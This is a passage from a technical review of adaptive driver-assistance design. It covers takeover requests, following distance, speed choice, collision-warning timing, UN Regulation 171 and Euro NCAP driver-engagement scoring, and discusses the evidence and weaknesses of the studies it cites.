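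A signal can also come too early. In seven of the 68 cases with pedestrians, drivers in Munich looked up and then went back to the game before the takeover request arrived, although the two signals were only seven seconds apart. Other experiments used much longer gaps. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance?*, sent a monitoring request 30 seconds ahead and recorded drivers' brain activity. An experiment described below, which matched the warning's channel to the driver's task, used about 40 seconds. None of these experiments compared different gaps, so the best gap is still unknown.

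The delay before the driver notices the signal also matters. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a peppermint scent as a first signal, sprayed either with the beep of the takeover request or three seconds before it. People in a pilot noticed the scent about three seconds after it was sprayed, so the early scent would have reached drivers at about the same time as the beep. Drivers remembered smelling it in only two of eight cases when it came early and in eight of 13 when it came with the beep. Technical faults left 33 usable takeovers out of 54, and Wang and colleagues present the work as exploratory. The timing did not depend on what the driver was doing, and the drivers had no other task.

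### Adapting the channel to the driver's task

Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, matched the channel of an early warning to what the driver was doing, since a driver who is reading might miss an icon on the windscreen and one wearing headphones might miss a voice. Drivers playing a phone game got a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate twice, those reading a book heard a voice, and those chatting with a passenger saw a message on the windscreen. The text, voice and windscreen warnings all asked the driver to pay attention. Each warning came about 40 seconds before a takeover request, which gave drivers five seconds to take control.

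The baseline version used a voice for every activity, with the same timing. Nineteen drivers tried both. They took over faster and strayed less from their lane with the matched channel. More of them rated it safer, but they also tended to find it more disruptive.

The analysis makes the result look more certain than it is. Pakdamanian and colleagues ran their tests with 443 degrees of freedom, which treats each of 452 takeovers as if it came from a different person. A comparison of two versions driven by the same 19 people would normally have 18. The effect on reaction time was large and could well remain significant under a stricter test, but the reported p-values are little guide to how well it would carry over to other drivers. Every version in the experiment also included an early warning, so it can help in choosing a warning channel but not in deciding whether to warn early.

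### Adapting the strength and the place of the signal

*Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request* (Umpaipant, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested mild and strong alerts, using typing on a phone as the distraction. Drivers in the adaptive group got a mild or strong alert depending on how distracted they were, while other drivers got the same strength throughout. Adaptive alerts cut response times by about 1.75 seconds on average, and drivers did not find the strong ones very annoying.

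The 1.75-second gain is surprisingly large, four times the improvement in braking that Lu and colleagues measured. Umpaipant excluded cases in which drivers took over before any alert sounded, which left some conditions in the single-strength groups with no data. The difference may therefore partly reflect which drivers remained.

At the German research centre DFKI, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, looked at where the signal appears. Twenty-nine drivers got a takeover request seven seconds before a collision, either in their line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. Afterwards, the researchers sorted the drivers into two clusters by their gaze:

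- The 14 drivers who spent longer looking at the road missed four requests. They responded in about 2.75 seconds wherever the request appeared.
- The 15 drivers whose gaze stayed longer on their other task missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet. They responded about a second faster to the windscreen display, counting each missed request as seven seconds.

This is a good reason to adapt the display to the driver, or simply to put every request on the windscreen, since attentive drivers did no worse with requests there. But the clusters overlap a good deal, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate, and the researchers formed them from the same drives they used to compare the displays.

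Gomaa and colleagues also had 37 drivers take over with fixed time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. They used the two experiments to derive rules for an adaptive system, which they have not tested. One rule gives drivers a shorter time budget and shows the takeover request on the lower display before a hazard in simple surroundings. This rule seems hard to justify, because drivers missed many requests on the lower display.

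Two further projects are at an earlier stage. *AMI*, a preliminary simulator study, estimated attention from head movements and adapted augmented-reality cues to it. About twenty drivers tended to do slightly better with the adaptation and felt less mental workload. Lim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Time to Focus on the Road*, designed a monitoring request that adapts to the urgency and criticality of the traffic. Drivers in their simulator wanted a more forceful interruption in urgent situations and a gentler one otherwise, but always wanted to understand the risk. Lim and colleagues proposed their interface after asking drivers what they needed, so they have no takeover results to compare with those of a fixed request.

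### Adjusting the timing after each handover

The 2023 traffic-jam study by Gaspar and colleagues, described earlier, adjusted each driver's notice based on the result of their previous handover, not on their attention. This rule would be flawed in a real car, because a driver who succeeded while happening to look up would get less notice the next time, when they might be looking down at their emails.

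The flaw could be serious because success in the study depended heavily on where drivers were looking. Video showed that some drivers glanced up now and then, presumably to see what was coming, while others hardly looked up at all. A driver's past success may therefore reflect a habit of glancing up, which a reminder could encourage, more than any fixed speed at taking over.

### More notice or more awareness

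The table sets out what each experiment varied.

| Experiment | What varied | What it depended on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and colleagues, 2018, early message | Timing of the first signal | Driver's attention | Fixed seven-second request |
| Gaspar and colleagues, 2018, reminders | Reminders during the drive | Driver's attention | No reminders |
| Lu and colleagues | An added monitoring request | Location | Takeover request only |
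| Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022 | Channel | Driver's task | A voice for every task |
| Umpaipant | Strength | Driver's distraction | One strength throughout |
| Gaspar and colleagues, 2023 | Timing of the request | Success in the last handover | No fixed-timing group |

Only the Iowa experiment on the early message compared a handover signal timed to the driver's attention with one given at a fixed time, and it had eight drivers in each group. The formulas for adaptive budgets in the previous section have not been tested this way.

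Keeping the driver aware beforehand has somewhat better support. Reminded drivers in Iowa kept closer to their lane when the automation failed, and drivers in Munich who had received a monitoring request braked earlier and stayed further from a collision. Awareness also helps when the car has no advance sign of trouble and so cannot give extra notice. However, a monitoring request takes away a few seconds of the freedom that Level 3 is meant to give drivers, and reminders every 30 seconds could take away most of it.

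The Iowa result is weaker evidence against extra notice than it might seem, because the experiment added only three seconds and its drivers may already have had enough time. On the Swedish test track, drivers who got nine extra seconds kept nearly all of them as buffer. Those drivers got the extra time whether or not they were distracted, so the result supports longer notice for everybody, but the experiment didn't test whether a camera should decide who gets it.

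For the driver reading as the car approaches mapped roadworks, the best-supported choice is therefore to send every driver a monitoring request, then a takeover request with ample time to respond. Neither signal depends on the camera, so the car still sends both if the camera fails to detect that the driver is reading.

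## Changing speed, following distance and manoeuvres

A monitoring request helps only if the car has information about the roadworks early enough to send one. If the car first detects the closed lane at the edge of its sensor range, the driver's chances of responding in time depend on the car's speed, its following distance and whether it is changing lanes. The car can adapt all three to the driver's attention.

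### How large a gap a driver needs

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop. If its speed is u and it slows at a rate c, it covers u²/(2c) before it stops. The car behind travels at speed v. During the driver's reaction time t it covers v·t, and then it brakes at a rate b and covers another v²/(2b). To avoid a collision, the gap d between the two vehicles must be at least:

d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

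Speeds are in metres per second and braking rates in m/s². The formula compares where the two vehicles stop, which is enough as long as the vehicle ahead stops first, as it does in these examples.

If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the gap is v·t. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 45 metres, and one who reacts in 3 seconds needs 90. Weaker brakes add a distance that doesn't depend on the driver's attention. If the car can brake at only 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², both drivers need another 19 metres.

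### Where a larger gap pays off

Adaptive cruise control brakes by itself. If it starts braking half a second after the vehicle ahead and brakes just as hard, it needs a 15-metre gap at 30 m/s, whatever the driver is doing. The rest of the 45- or 90-metre gap matters only when the driver has to step in.

One such case is cruise control that brakes too gently. If it slows the car at 4 m/s² while the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 71 metres. If the gap is only 45 metres, the driver or the emergency braking system has to brake harder.

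In another case, the sensors lose the vehicle ahead altogether. If this happens while a car is holding 108 km/h behind a lorry doing 90 km/h, the car closes in at 5 m/s and would reach the lorry in 9 seconds from 45 metres, or 18 seconds from 90 metres. A driver who looks up from a phone every ten seconds might look up too late with the smaller gap, but would have at least eight seconds to spare with the larger one.

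A car driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead takes more than 22 seconds to widen the gap from 45 to 90 metres, and a three-second look at a phone is over long before then. A larger gap therefore suits longer-lasting states, such as when a driver is drowsy or is watching a film at Level 3.

Consumer tests reward a longer following time mainly as a response to sleepiness. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which grades Level 2 systems separately from the star rating, gives five points to a car that warns the driver and lengthens its following time as soon as it detects a microsleep, and another five if it does the same for sleep. Manufacturers can also earn these points with a different intervention if they demonstrate a safety benefit. A microsleep may last up to several seconds, which is too short for the car to open much extra distance,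 so the larger gap will mostly protect a driver who nods off again.

For ordinary distraction, the scoring gives manufacturers little reason to do more than warn the driver. A car can earn up to 20 points for responding to long glances, repeated short glances and phone use. Warnings in every test scenario earn 15 points, and blocking the system after repeated distraction earns four more. A car that also changed its speed or following distance could gain only one more point.

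UN Regulation 171, the rule for Level 2 systems, does not tie following distance to the driver's attention either. According to UNECE, the car meets the requirement on following distance if it always shows the driver the current setting or informs the driver on first use that the setting is below two seconds.

### What larger gaps cost other traffic

If every car in a lane is 5 metres long, travels at 30 m/s and keeps a gap of 45 metres, about 2,160 cars an hour pass a given point. With gaps of 90 metres, this falls to about 1,140. If one driver in ten is distracted and only their cars keep the larger gap, the lane carries about 1,980 cars an hour, a loss of 8 per cent. On a busy motorway, that could be enough to cause a queue.

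Other drivers are also more likely to move into a large gap. If a car cuts into the middle of a 90-metre gap, about 42 metres remain, and the car behind needs another 24 seconds, travelling 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, to restore the original distance. In heavy traffic, another car may well move in before then.

If the car brakes sharply to restore the gap, the driver behind may brake harder still, and the disturbance grows as it travels back through the traffic. Engineers call this string instability. The amended Regulation 171 in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) addresses it for Level 2 systems that can start manoeuvres themselves or let drivers take their hands off the wheel. After another vehicle cuts in, these systems must restore a safe distance as soon as possible without braking hard, except in an emergency.

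### Using speed to buy time

A car that detects a limit of its automation 250 metres ahead reaches it in 6.9 seconds at 130 km/h and in 9.0 seconds at 100 km/h. Driving more slowly therefore gives the driver about two more seconds.

Those two seconds help distracted drivers a good deal. The table shows how many drivers would have less than four seconds left after taking over, based on the illustrative takeover times from earlier, which have a median of 3.0 seconds for distracted drivers.

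| How the car drives | Time before the limit | Distracted drivers with less than 4 s left |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h throughout | 6.9 s | 52% |
| 130 km/h, then slows to 100 at 2 m/s² once it detects the limit | 8.4 s | 23% |
| 100 km/h throughout | 9.0 s | 15% |

The middle row is the most useful for a designer. A car that starts to slow as soon as it detects the limit gains most of the extra time, and it can do this without a camera, whoever is driving. Driving slowly for the whole journey adds only 0.6 seconds.

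Slowing down also adds much more time to the trip. A 100-kilometre motorway trip takes 46 minutes at 130 km/h and an hour at 100. The slower car is also an obstacle to faster traffic. A vehicle coming up behind at 130 km/h approaches it at a relative speed of 8.3 m/s and closes a 100-metre gap in 12 seconds. If that vehicle's driver is also distracted, slowing down has moved some of the risk from the front of the car to the back.

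The case for slowing down in advance is stronger where people walk or cycle on the road. In tests where a car approaches a pedestrian or cyclist at a much higher speed, Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to have the car slow down early if the camera shows that the driver is inattentive.

### Putting a driver model inside the controller

The rules so far simply make the car slow down or drop back if the driver looks distracted. A more ambitious controller uses a model of the driver to choose how the car should drive.

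Many such controllers use model predictive control. Several times a second, the controller plans what the car should do over the next few seconds, carries out only the first step and then plans again with new measurements. With a driver model, it can also account for what the driver is likely to do over those seconds.

In one form of semi-autonomous control, the person drives, and predictions of their behaviour determine when the car intervenes. If the likely paths all stay in the lane, the controller does not intervene. If too many of them leave it, the controller adds some steering or braking. A distracted driver is harder to predict, so the likely paths spread out more and the car intervenes sooner. Engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Ruzena Bajcsy and Francesco Borrelli, worked on this approach from about 2012. Their papers include *Safe semi-autonomous control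 with enhanced driver modeling* (2012) and *Stochastic predictive control for semi-autonomous vehicles with an uncertain driver model* (2013).

The driver model limits how accurate the forecast can be. In *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016) argue that the danger depends on the situation, the driver's weaknesses and how the driver compensates for being distracted, as well as on the driver's attention. For example, a driver might wait for a straight stretch of road before looking at the phone.

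Their method infers the goals that would explain recorded driving, while allowing for drivers who pursue those goals imperfectly. On recordings of seven drivers in real traffic, it predicted lane keeping more accurately than a baseline made from established models, across different speeds and road layouts. It also generalised better to speeds that were missing from its training data. The sample was small, and the study measured prediction errors, not avoided crashes.

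*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) covers the related problem of how drivers divide their time between the road and another task. A controller could use predictions of this behaviour to keep a larger margin just before the driver is likely to look down.

### Treating attention as a hidden state

A camera's reading of the driver's attention can be wrong, so the controller should treat that reading as uncertain. It can do this by modelling attention as a hidden state, which it cannot observe directly but can estimate as a probability. Engineers call a planning problem with hidden states a partially observable Markov decision process.

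In a simplified example with illustrative numbers, a planner of this type chooses a motorway speed in steps of 10 km/h for a car whose sensors can detect a closed lane 250 metres ahead.

1. The planner starts with a 20 per cent probability that the driver is distracted.
2. It updates this probability with the camera's classification. Suppose the camera misses 10 per cent of distracted drivers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of attentive ones. If it classes the driver as attentive, the probability of distraction falls to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 3 per cent.
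3. For each speed, it calculates the chance that the driver would have less than four seconds left after taking over. It uses the takeover times of attentive and distracted drivers and weights them by the probability from step 2.
4. It chooses the fastest speed at which this chance is no more than 10 per cent, and repeats the calculation when the camera delivers a new estimate.

| Camera's classification | Probability that the driver is distracted | Speed chosen |
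|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3% | 120 km/h |
| None, because it has lost the face | 20% | 110 km/h |
| Distracted | 82% | 90 km/h |

A planner like this needs no special rule for when the camera loses the driver's face, because it falls back on its earlier estimate of the driver's attention. It also accounts for the camera's accuracy. If the camera missed 30 per cent of distracted drivers instead of 10, the planner would choose 110 km/h even for a driver classed as attentive. Its options could also include a reminder, since a driver who looks up at once gives the car new evidence.

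The miss rate in step 2 is hard to estimate because it should include drivers who look at the road while their mind is elsewhere, and researchers lack a reliable way to count them. If an engineer leaves them out, the miss rate will be too low and the planner will choose speeds that are too high.

### A controller that anticipates when the driver will step in

*Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a cruise controller that includes a model of the driver, although the model's hidden state is the driver's distrust of the automation, not their attention. The aim is to prevent voluntary takeovers by drivers who are worried by the car's behaviour.

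As the car follows another vehicle, a model of the driver adds up evidence that would make the driver distrust the automation. When the total reaches a threshold, the modelled driver takes over. The controller learned by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning, to choose speeds that keep the total low and smooth out disturbances in the traffic.

The study compared it over 2,000 simulations with IDM-PID, which combines a standard car-following formula with feedback control, and with another controller labelled HL. The table shows when the driver took over in two example runs.

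| Controller | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| With the distrust model | No takeover | 41.1 s |
| IDM-PID | 47 s | 37.1 s |
| HL | 24.1 s | 29 s |

In the first run, the speeds of the car and the vehicle behind it were also much smoother with the new controller. When the driver did take over in the second run, the transition was smoother than with the other controllers.

The controller performed well with a simulated driver, but its performance with real drivers depends on whether they lose trust in the same way. A driver who takes over may also have seen a real problem, and a car that has learned to avoid worrying its driver could discourage the supervision that Level 2 depends on. A driver looking at a phone would presumably notice little of the car's behaviour, so a similar model for attention would have to treat the absence of a takeover as ambiguous.

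### Lane changes the car withholds

The clearest existing rules on adapting to the driver's attention concern manoeuvres. Regulation 171 defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Its 01 series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), these amendments extended the regulation to Level 2 systems that start manoeuvres themselves and to systems that let drivers keep their hands off the wheel.

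The amended regulation asks more of the driver's attention when the driver has less of a part in the decision:

| Who starts the lane change | What the regulation requires of the driver |
|---|---|
| The driver commands it | The car has not detected that the driver is disengaged and is not giving a disengagement warning |
| The car proposes it and the driver confirms | The same, and the driver has looked where the manoeuvre requires within a suitable period beforehand |
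| The car decides | The same, and the car has not asked the driver to look at the road in the previous seven seconds |

The car may start a lane change by itself only on a motorway, with the normal hands-on rules in force, and only after giving the driver time to reject it. The manufacturer must document further strategies for making sure the driver is watching.

Suppose such a car approaches a slow lorry at 120 km/h while its driver is looking at a phone. The car prompts the driver to look up, and the driver does, but the car must still wait out the seven seconds before it can overtake. At that speed, it would travel 233 metres in that time. This is far stricter than the Iowa counter described earlier, which clears any distraction after at most six seconds and a short one after two.

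When the car temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, the regulation forbids it from leaving its lane.

The margin for other road users does not depend on how attentive the automated car's driver is. When the car changes lanes, a driver approaching from behind in the target lane must be able to stay at least one second behind it without braking harder than 3 m/s², assuming braking starts no earlier than 1.4 seconds after the car begins to move sideways. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the gap must be at least 51 metres.

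The UN working party on automated vehicles has proposed a more exact definition of disengagement. Under a draft from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the car would have to withhold a manoeuvre only once the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in that time. The two-second threshold would stop a mirror check from cancelling a lane change, but it would also let the car pull out just after the driver had looked down. The working party sent the proposal for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

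### From a reminder to a stop

If the driver keeps looking away, the car must escalate its response. Between the first warnings and the final stop, it issues a direct control alert, which tells the driver to start steering immediately. An earlier section gives the timing of both the first warnings and the stop.

The amended regulation has stricter rules for hands-off driving, which it allows on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The first request to look at the road must then come within 5 seconds of the driver looking away at speeds up to 60 km/h, and within 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The limit falls linearly in between. The table shows the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away at 120 km/h and never looks back.

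| Step | Normal hands-on rules | Hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5.0 s (167 m) | 3.7 s (124 m) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8.0 s (267 m) | 6.7 s (224 m) |
| Direct control alert | 13.0 s (433 m) | 11.7 s (390 m) |
| Car begins to stop safely | 18.0 s (600 m) | 16.7 s (557 m) |

The sequence does not require the car to slow down or increase its following distance before the last step. It is designed for a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, and helps much less when a driver looks away for six seconds just as the vehicle ahead brakes. A manufacturer could have the car ease off the accelerator at the first request. Easing off gently also signals to the driver that a response is needed, and has little effect on other traffic.

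The rules are meant to prevent drivers from resetting the sequence with a quick glance. A driver counts as visually engaged again after looking at the road for long enough, which may be as little as 0.2 seconds. But if the driver then looks away for at least one second within the next two seconds, the car immediately issues a new request. In hands-off driving, the car must also request attention if the driver's gaze has not moved for a long time, which may catch some drivers who are staring ahead without taking anything in.

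The car must look for a suitable place to stop. If it can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway. Euro NCAP gives ten points if the car comes to a controlled stop or slows to a crawl when the driver is unresponsive, and up to five more if it first moves out of the way.

After that, the driver is temporarily locked out of the system. UNECE's 2024 text required a lock-out for the rest of the trip only after more than one such stop. The 01 series requires a lock-out of at least 30 minutes after a single stop, at most two direct control alerts caused by prolonged inattention, or at most three stronger requests within 30 minutes. Euro NCAP's lock-out lasts for the rest of the journey and follows three distractions within 30 minutes.

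### Less supervision or more

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted a further set of amendments, the 02 series (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, had criticised the plans in January in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). It said they would allow cars to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all types of road. Its main objection is that the safeguard only checks that drivers look ahead, and they can do that while thinking about something else.

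Some governments also had doubts. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but feared that the new freedoms would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force chair replied that each version added uses and was not meant to fix safety defects in the previous one. This did not answer China's question, and nobody at the meeting appears to have offered crash data.

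Another possible response to inattention is to switch the car to manual control, which can be dangerous. According to Nebula's *Nvidia patents car system that takes over driving if you look away*, the US patent office granted Nvidia a patent in November 2026 on using cameras and neural networks to judge a driver's state and switch between automated and manual control based on it. The first claim covers switching in either direction. The patent is not evidence that any car uses the system. Switching to automated control when a driver looks away could help if the automation can handle the road, but switching to manual control at that moment would hand the car to someone who is not looking.

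## Adjusting collision warnings and emergency braking

Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. Both act in the last few seconds before a crash, when small changes in timing matter most. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP's ratings have given credit to cars whose systems react sooner when the driver is distracted. The same rules let a car do less when the driver is watching the road. The idea of doing both is about twenty years old and began largely as a way to reduce needless warnings.

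### Why one warning time suits nobody

A collision warning has to leave the driver enough time to react and brake. *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*, by Smith, Witt and colleagues, reports that distracted drivers in simulators often take more than three seconds to brake for something unexpected. A system that always allowed three seconds would keep warning attentive drivers about vehicles they had already seen, and one that allowed less than a second would often warn distracted drivers too late. Without a camera to monitor the driver, designers have to compromise on about 1.5 seconds, which is too short for distracted drivers and still annoys attentive ones.

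A US field test shows how drivers receive such a compromise. Ninety-six people each drove a car with collision warning for four weeks and covered 137,000 miles (220,000 km) in total. When they steered and controlled the speed themselves, the car warned them about once every 115 kilometres. Drivers later reviewed their own warnings and judged how useful they had been:

- When the vehicle ahead stayed in their lane throughout, they found 53 per cent of the warnings useful.
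- When it was moving into or out of their lane, they found 33 per cent useful.
- When the object had never been in their lane, as with a bridge, they found 14 per cent useful.

The three kinds were about equally common, so drivers found about three in ten warnings useful overall. Their two most frequent suggestions were to reduce needless warnings and to let them switch the system off in some circumstances.

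The number of warnings poorly predicts how much drivers mind them. In a similar test with 78 drivers, lane departure warnings came about six times as often per kilometre, yet drivers rated that system more favourably. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because drivers could see the line they had crossed, whereas nothing on the road shows when a collision warning is due. They also cite an experiment in which warnings about real but harmless events barely affected trust, while warnings with no apparent cause reduced both trust and compliance.

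### The SAVE-IT car

Lexus introduced a driver monitor in 2006. Around the same time, the US Department of Transportation funded SAVE-IT, a programme in which the supplier Delphi built a Buick that adjusted its warnings to the driver's head position. A camera on the steering column measured how far the driver's head was turned left or right. The University of Michigan evaluated the car, and *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype* (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008) describes its rules.

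The collision warning assumed that the driver would react after a certain delay and then brake at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). It sounded when that would only just prevent a collision. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the car is closing on it at a speed w, the warning distance is:

warning distance = w × assumed delay + w² / (2 × 4.9)

The ordinary version assumed a delay of 2.6 seconds unless the driver was already braking. The adaptive version assumed 0.6 seconds for a driver facing forward, and a delay that grew with the time spent facing away. The table applies the rule to a car closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

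| Driver's head | Assumed delay | Warning distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing forward | 0.6 s | 16 m | 1.6 s |
| Turned away for 1.1 s | 2.6 s | 36 m | 3.6 s |
| Turned away for more than 2 s | 3.6 s | 46 m | 4.6 s |

The ordinary version used the middle row for all drivers. The adaptive car warned distracted drivers one second earlier than that and attentive drivers two seconds later. It gave no lane-departure warning if the driver had faced forward at any time in the previous two seconds.

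Twelve members of the public drove the car on a route of about 84 miles (135 km), once with each version, except for one who missed a drive because the car broke down. After adjusting for distance, the adaptive version cut lane departure warnings by 88 per cent and collision warnings by 60 per cent. The reduction in collision warnings would probably be smaller in an ordinary car, because the researchers had set the warning to sound early so that drivers would hear it often enough to judge it.

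The drivers in LeBlanc and colleagues' study accepted the adaptive version but showed no clear preference for it when asked directly. In Delphi's own earlier trials, 12 of 14 employees preferred the adaptive lane warning and 10 of 14 drivers preferred the adaptive collision warning. LeBlanc and colleagues recruited their drivers through a newspaper advertisement, so their result is probably the better guide to what customers would think, though 12 drivers are too few to settle it.

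Because the camera ignored whether the driver's head was tilted up or down, a driver reading a phone in their lap could count as facing forward and get the warning 1.6 seconds before impact instead of 3.6. LeBlanc and colleagues considered wrongly delayed warnings a larger safety concern than needless ones, and probably inevitable with the technology of the time. They also recommended adding a drowsiness detector, because a sleepy driver facing forward would get no lane departure warning.

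Earlier warnings helped distracted drivers in the programme's simulator. Smith and colleagues report that drivers began braking 2.3 seconds after the vehicle ahead braked, compared with 3.1 seconds with the standard timing. Although the warning came two seconds earlier, drivers braked only 0.8 seconds sooner.

The European AIDE project also tried adapting warnings. The University of Leeds' *Adaptive Integrated Driver-vehicle InterfacE (AIDE)* describes how the project developed an adaptive collision warning. Smith and colleagues call the project's results mixed for most types of adaptation. They suspect the underlying warnings were too sensitive, since drivers received about 70 an hour when the project combined collision and lane warnings.

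### Whether attentive drivers can do without warnings

Delaying or silencing warnings for attentive drivers is safe only if the warnings would have helped them little. Smith and colleagues base their case partly on the 100-car study of everyday driving. In 11 of its 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, the driver had looked away just before or as the trouble began. In the programme's simulator, attentive drivers released the accelerator at about the same time with or without a warning, although 10 to 15 per cent of these events ended in a crash.

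Lee and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier simulator experiment. Attentive drivers crashed in 14 per cent of cases without a warning and in none with one. Smith and colleagues suggest that the simulator's low resolution and contrast made it hard to see the vehicle ahead slowing down. If so, warnings may help attentive drivers in fog or at night. But the experiment also used lower speeds and gave warnings sooner, so the cause of the difference isn't certain.

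Drivers who are watching the road can still be thinking about something else. In another study that Smith and colleagues cite, a listening and speaking task delayed drivers' responses by up to 0.6 seconds when there were clues that the vehicle ahead was about to brake. In the 100-car study, the drivers in two of the 15 crashes seemed lost in thought. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest softening or delaying collision warnings for drivers facing forward instead of removing them, for example by dropping the sound but keeping a light or a seat vibration.

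The 15 crashes also allow a rough comparison between adaptive warnings and warnings that annoy drivers into switching them off. A system that warned only drivers who were looking away could have helped in at most 11 of the crashes. A system that warned every driver could have helped in all 15, but only while it was on. If both were equally effective when they warned, and nobody switched the adaptive system off, it would help in more crashes only if drivers kept the other system off for more than 27 per cent of their driving. Fifteen crashes are a very small sample, but the figure suggests that mild annoyance alone does not justify silencing warnings.

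### Euro NCAP's 200-millisecond rule

Euro NCAP (2025) announced that, to earn the highest ratings, cars would have to link the sensitivity of their assistance systems to the driver's state. It also acknowledged that consumers had criticized annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. The scheme is voluntary, and the European Transport Safety Council maintains in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that such ratings cannot replace legislation.

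Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the collision warning, the emergency braking or both to start at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is distracted or impaired than when the driver is attentive. This applies at least when the car approaches a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle or a slower car.

The change must take effect within one second of the driver continuously looking away, well before a long distraction triggers a warning. If the car detects that the driver is drowsy or asleep, it must make the change immediately.

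The more sensitive setting stays on for at least two seconds after a distraction ends. After a short glance, it can end once the driver has looked steadily at the road for one second. For an impaired driver, it lasts until the end of the journey unless the manufacturer can show that the car reliably detects recovery. Drivers cannot restore the normal setting themselves.

The table divides the 15 driver-monitoring points for distraction by what the car does about it.

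| Type of distraction | Warning about the distraction | Earlier collision warning or braking | Lane support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Repeated short looks | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All distraction | 5.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 15 |

The largest share of points goes to warning or braking earlier for a collision, a change an ordinary driver might never notice. When the driver looks at a mirror or the instruments, Euro NCAP gives no points for a distraction warning but full points for making collision warnings or braking more sensitive. That seems sensible, because a driver checking a mirror has a good reason to look away and may still miss the vehicle ahead braking. After the driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning of a journey, a car that also adjusts its sensitivity may omit later ones.

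### What 200 milliseconds is worth

Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) approaches a stationary car. Its emergency brakes slow it at 9 m/s², ignoring the moment they take to build up pressure. If they start t seconds before the car would have hit at its original speed v, the impact speed is:

impact speed = √( v² − 2 × 9 × v × t )

| Braking starts | Impact speed | Crash energy left |
|---|---|---|
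| 0.8 s before impact | 47 km/h | 35% |
| 1.0 s before impact | 35 km/h | 19% |
| 1.2 s before impact | 13 km/h | 3% |
| 1.24 s before impact | Car stops in time | 0% |

Starting to brake at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.0 reduces the collision speed from 35 km/h to 13 km/h. This reduction is larger than the one from 0.8 to 1.0 seconds because each extra metre of braking removes more speed when the car is moving slowly.

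Giving a warning 200 milliseconds earlier helps much less. Euro NCAP tests collision warnings with a robot that starts braking 1.2 seconds after the sound, at about 4 m/s². At 80 km/h, the robot can stop the car in time only if the warning comes at least 4.0 seconds before impact. A distracted driver who took three seconds to react would need the warning 5.8 seconds before impact, so giving it 0.2 seconds earlier would cover only a ninth of the difference. The driver might not even gain the full 0.2 seconds, because drivers in the SAVE-IT simulator braked earlier by only a small part of the extra warning time. A manufacturer can still meet the rule by changing only the warning.

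The one-second limit also means that a driver who looks down 0.8 seconds before the brakes would normally start may still get the attentive setting.

### How laboratories check the difference

The test procedure compares runs with an attentive driver to runs with a distracted one. The manufacturer can supply the times at which the system reacts, or the laboratory can measure them and average at least three runs. In the distracted runs, the test driver looks away at least two seconds before the car would react for an attentive driver, so the system has time to adjust.

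In another run, the driver looks away only 1.3 to 1.5 seconds before the expected reaction, which tests the one-second limit with a margin of a few tenths of a second.

Euro NCAP picks the type of distraction and the traffic scene at random, with test speeds between 30 and 80 km/h. It limits the laboratory to eight of these distraction checks per car, covering both collision and lane systems, and one check for sleep or microsleep. If the car fails a check, the manufacturer can argue for a repeat. If Euro NCAP agrees, the laboratory runs the test twice more at the manufacturer's expense, and the car must pass both times.

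Eight checks cover only a few of the many combinations of gaze direction, speed and obstacle in which a car might fail. For the rest, the assessment depends on the manufacturer's own dossier.

### What the rating says about an attentive driver

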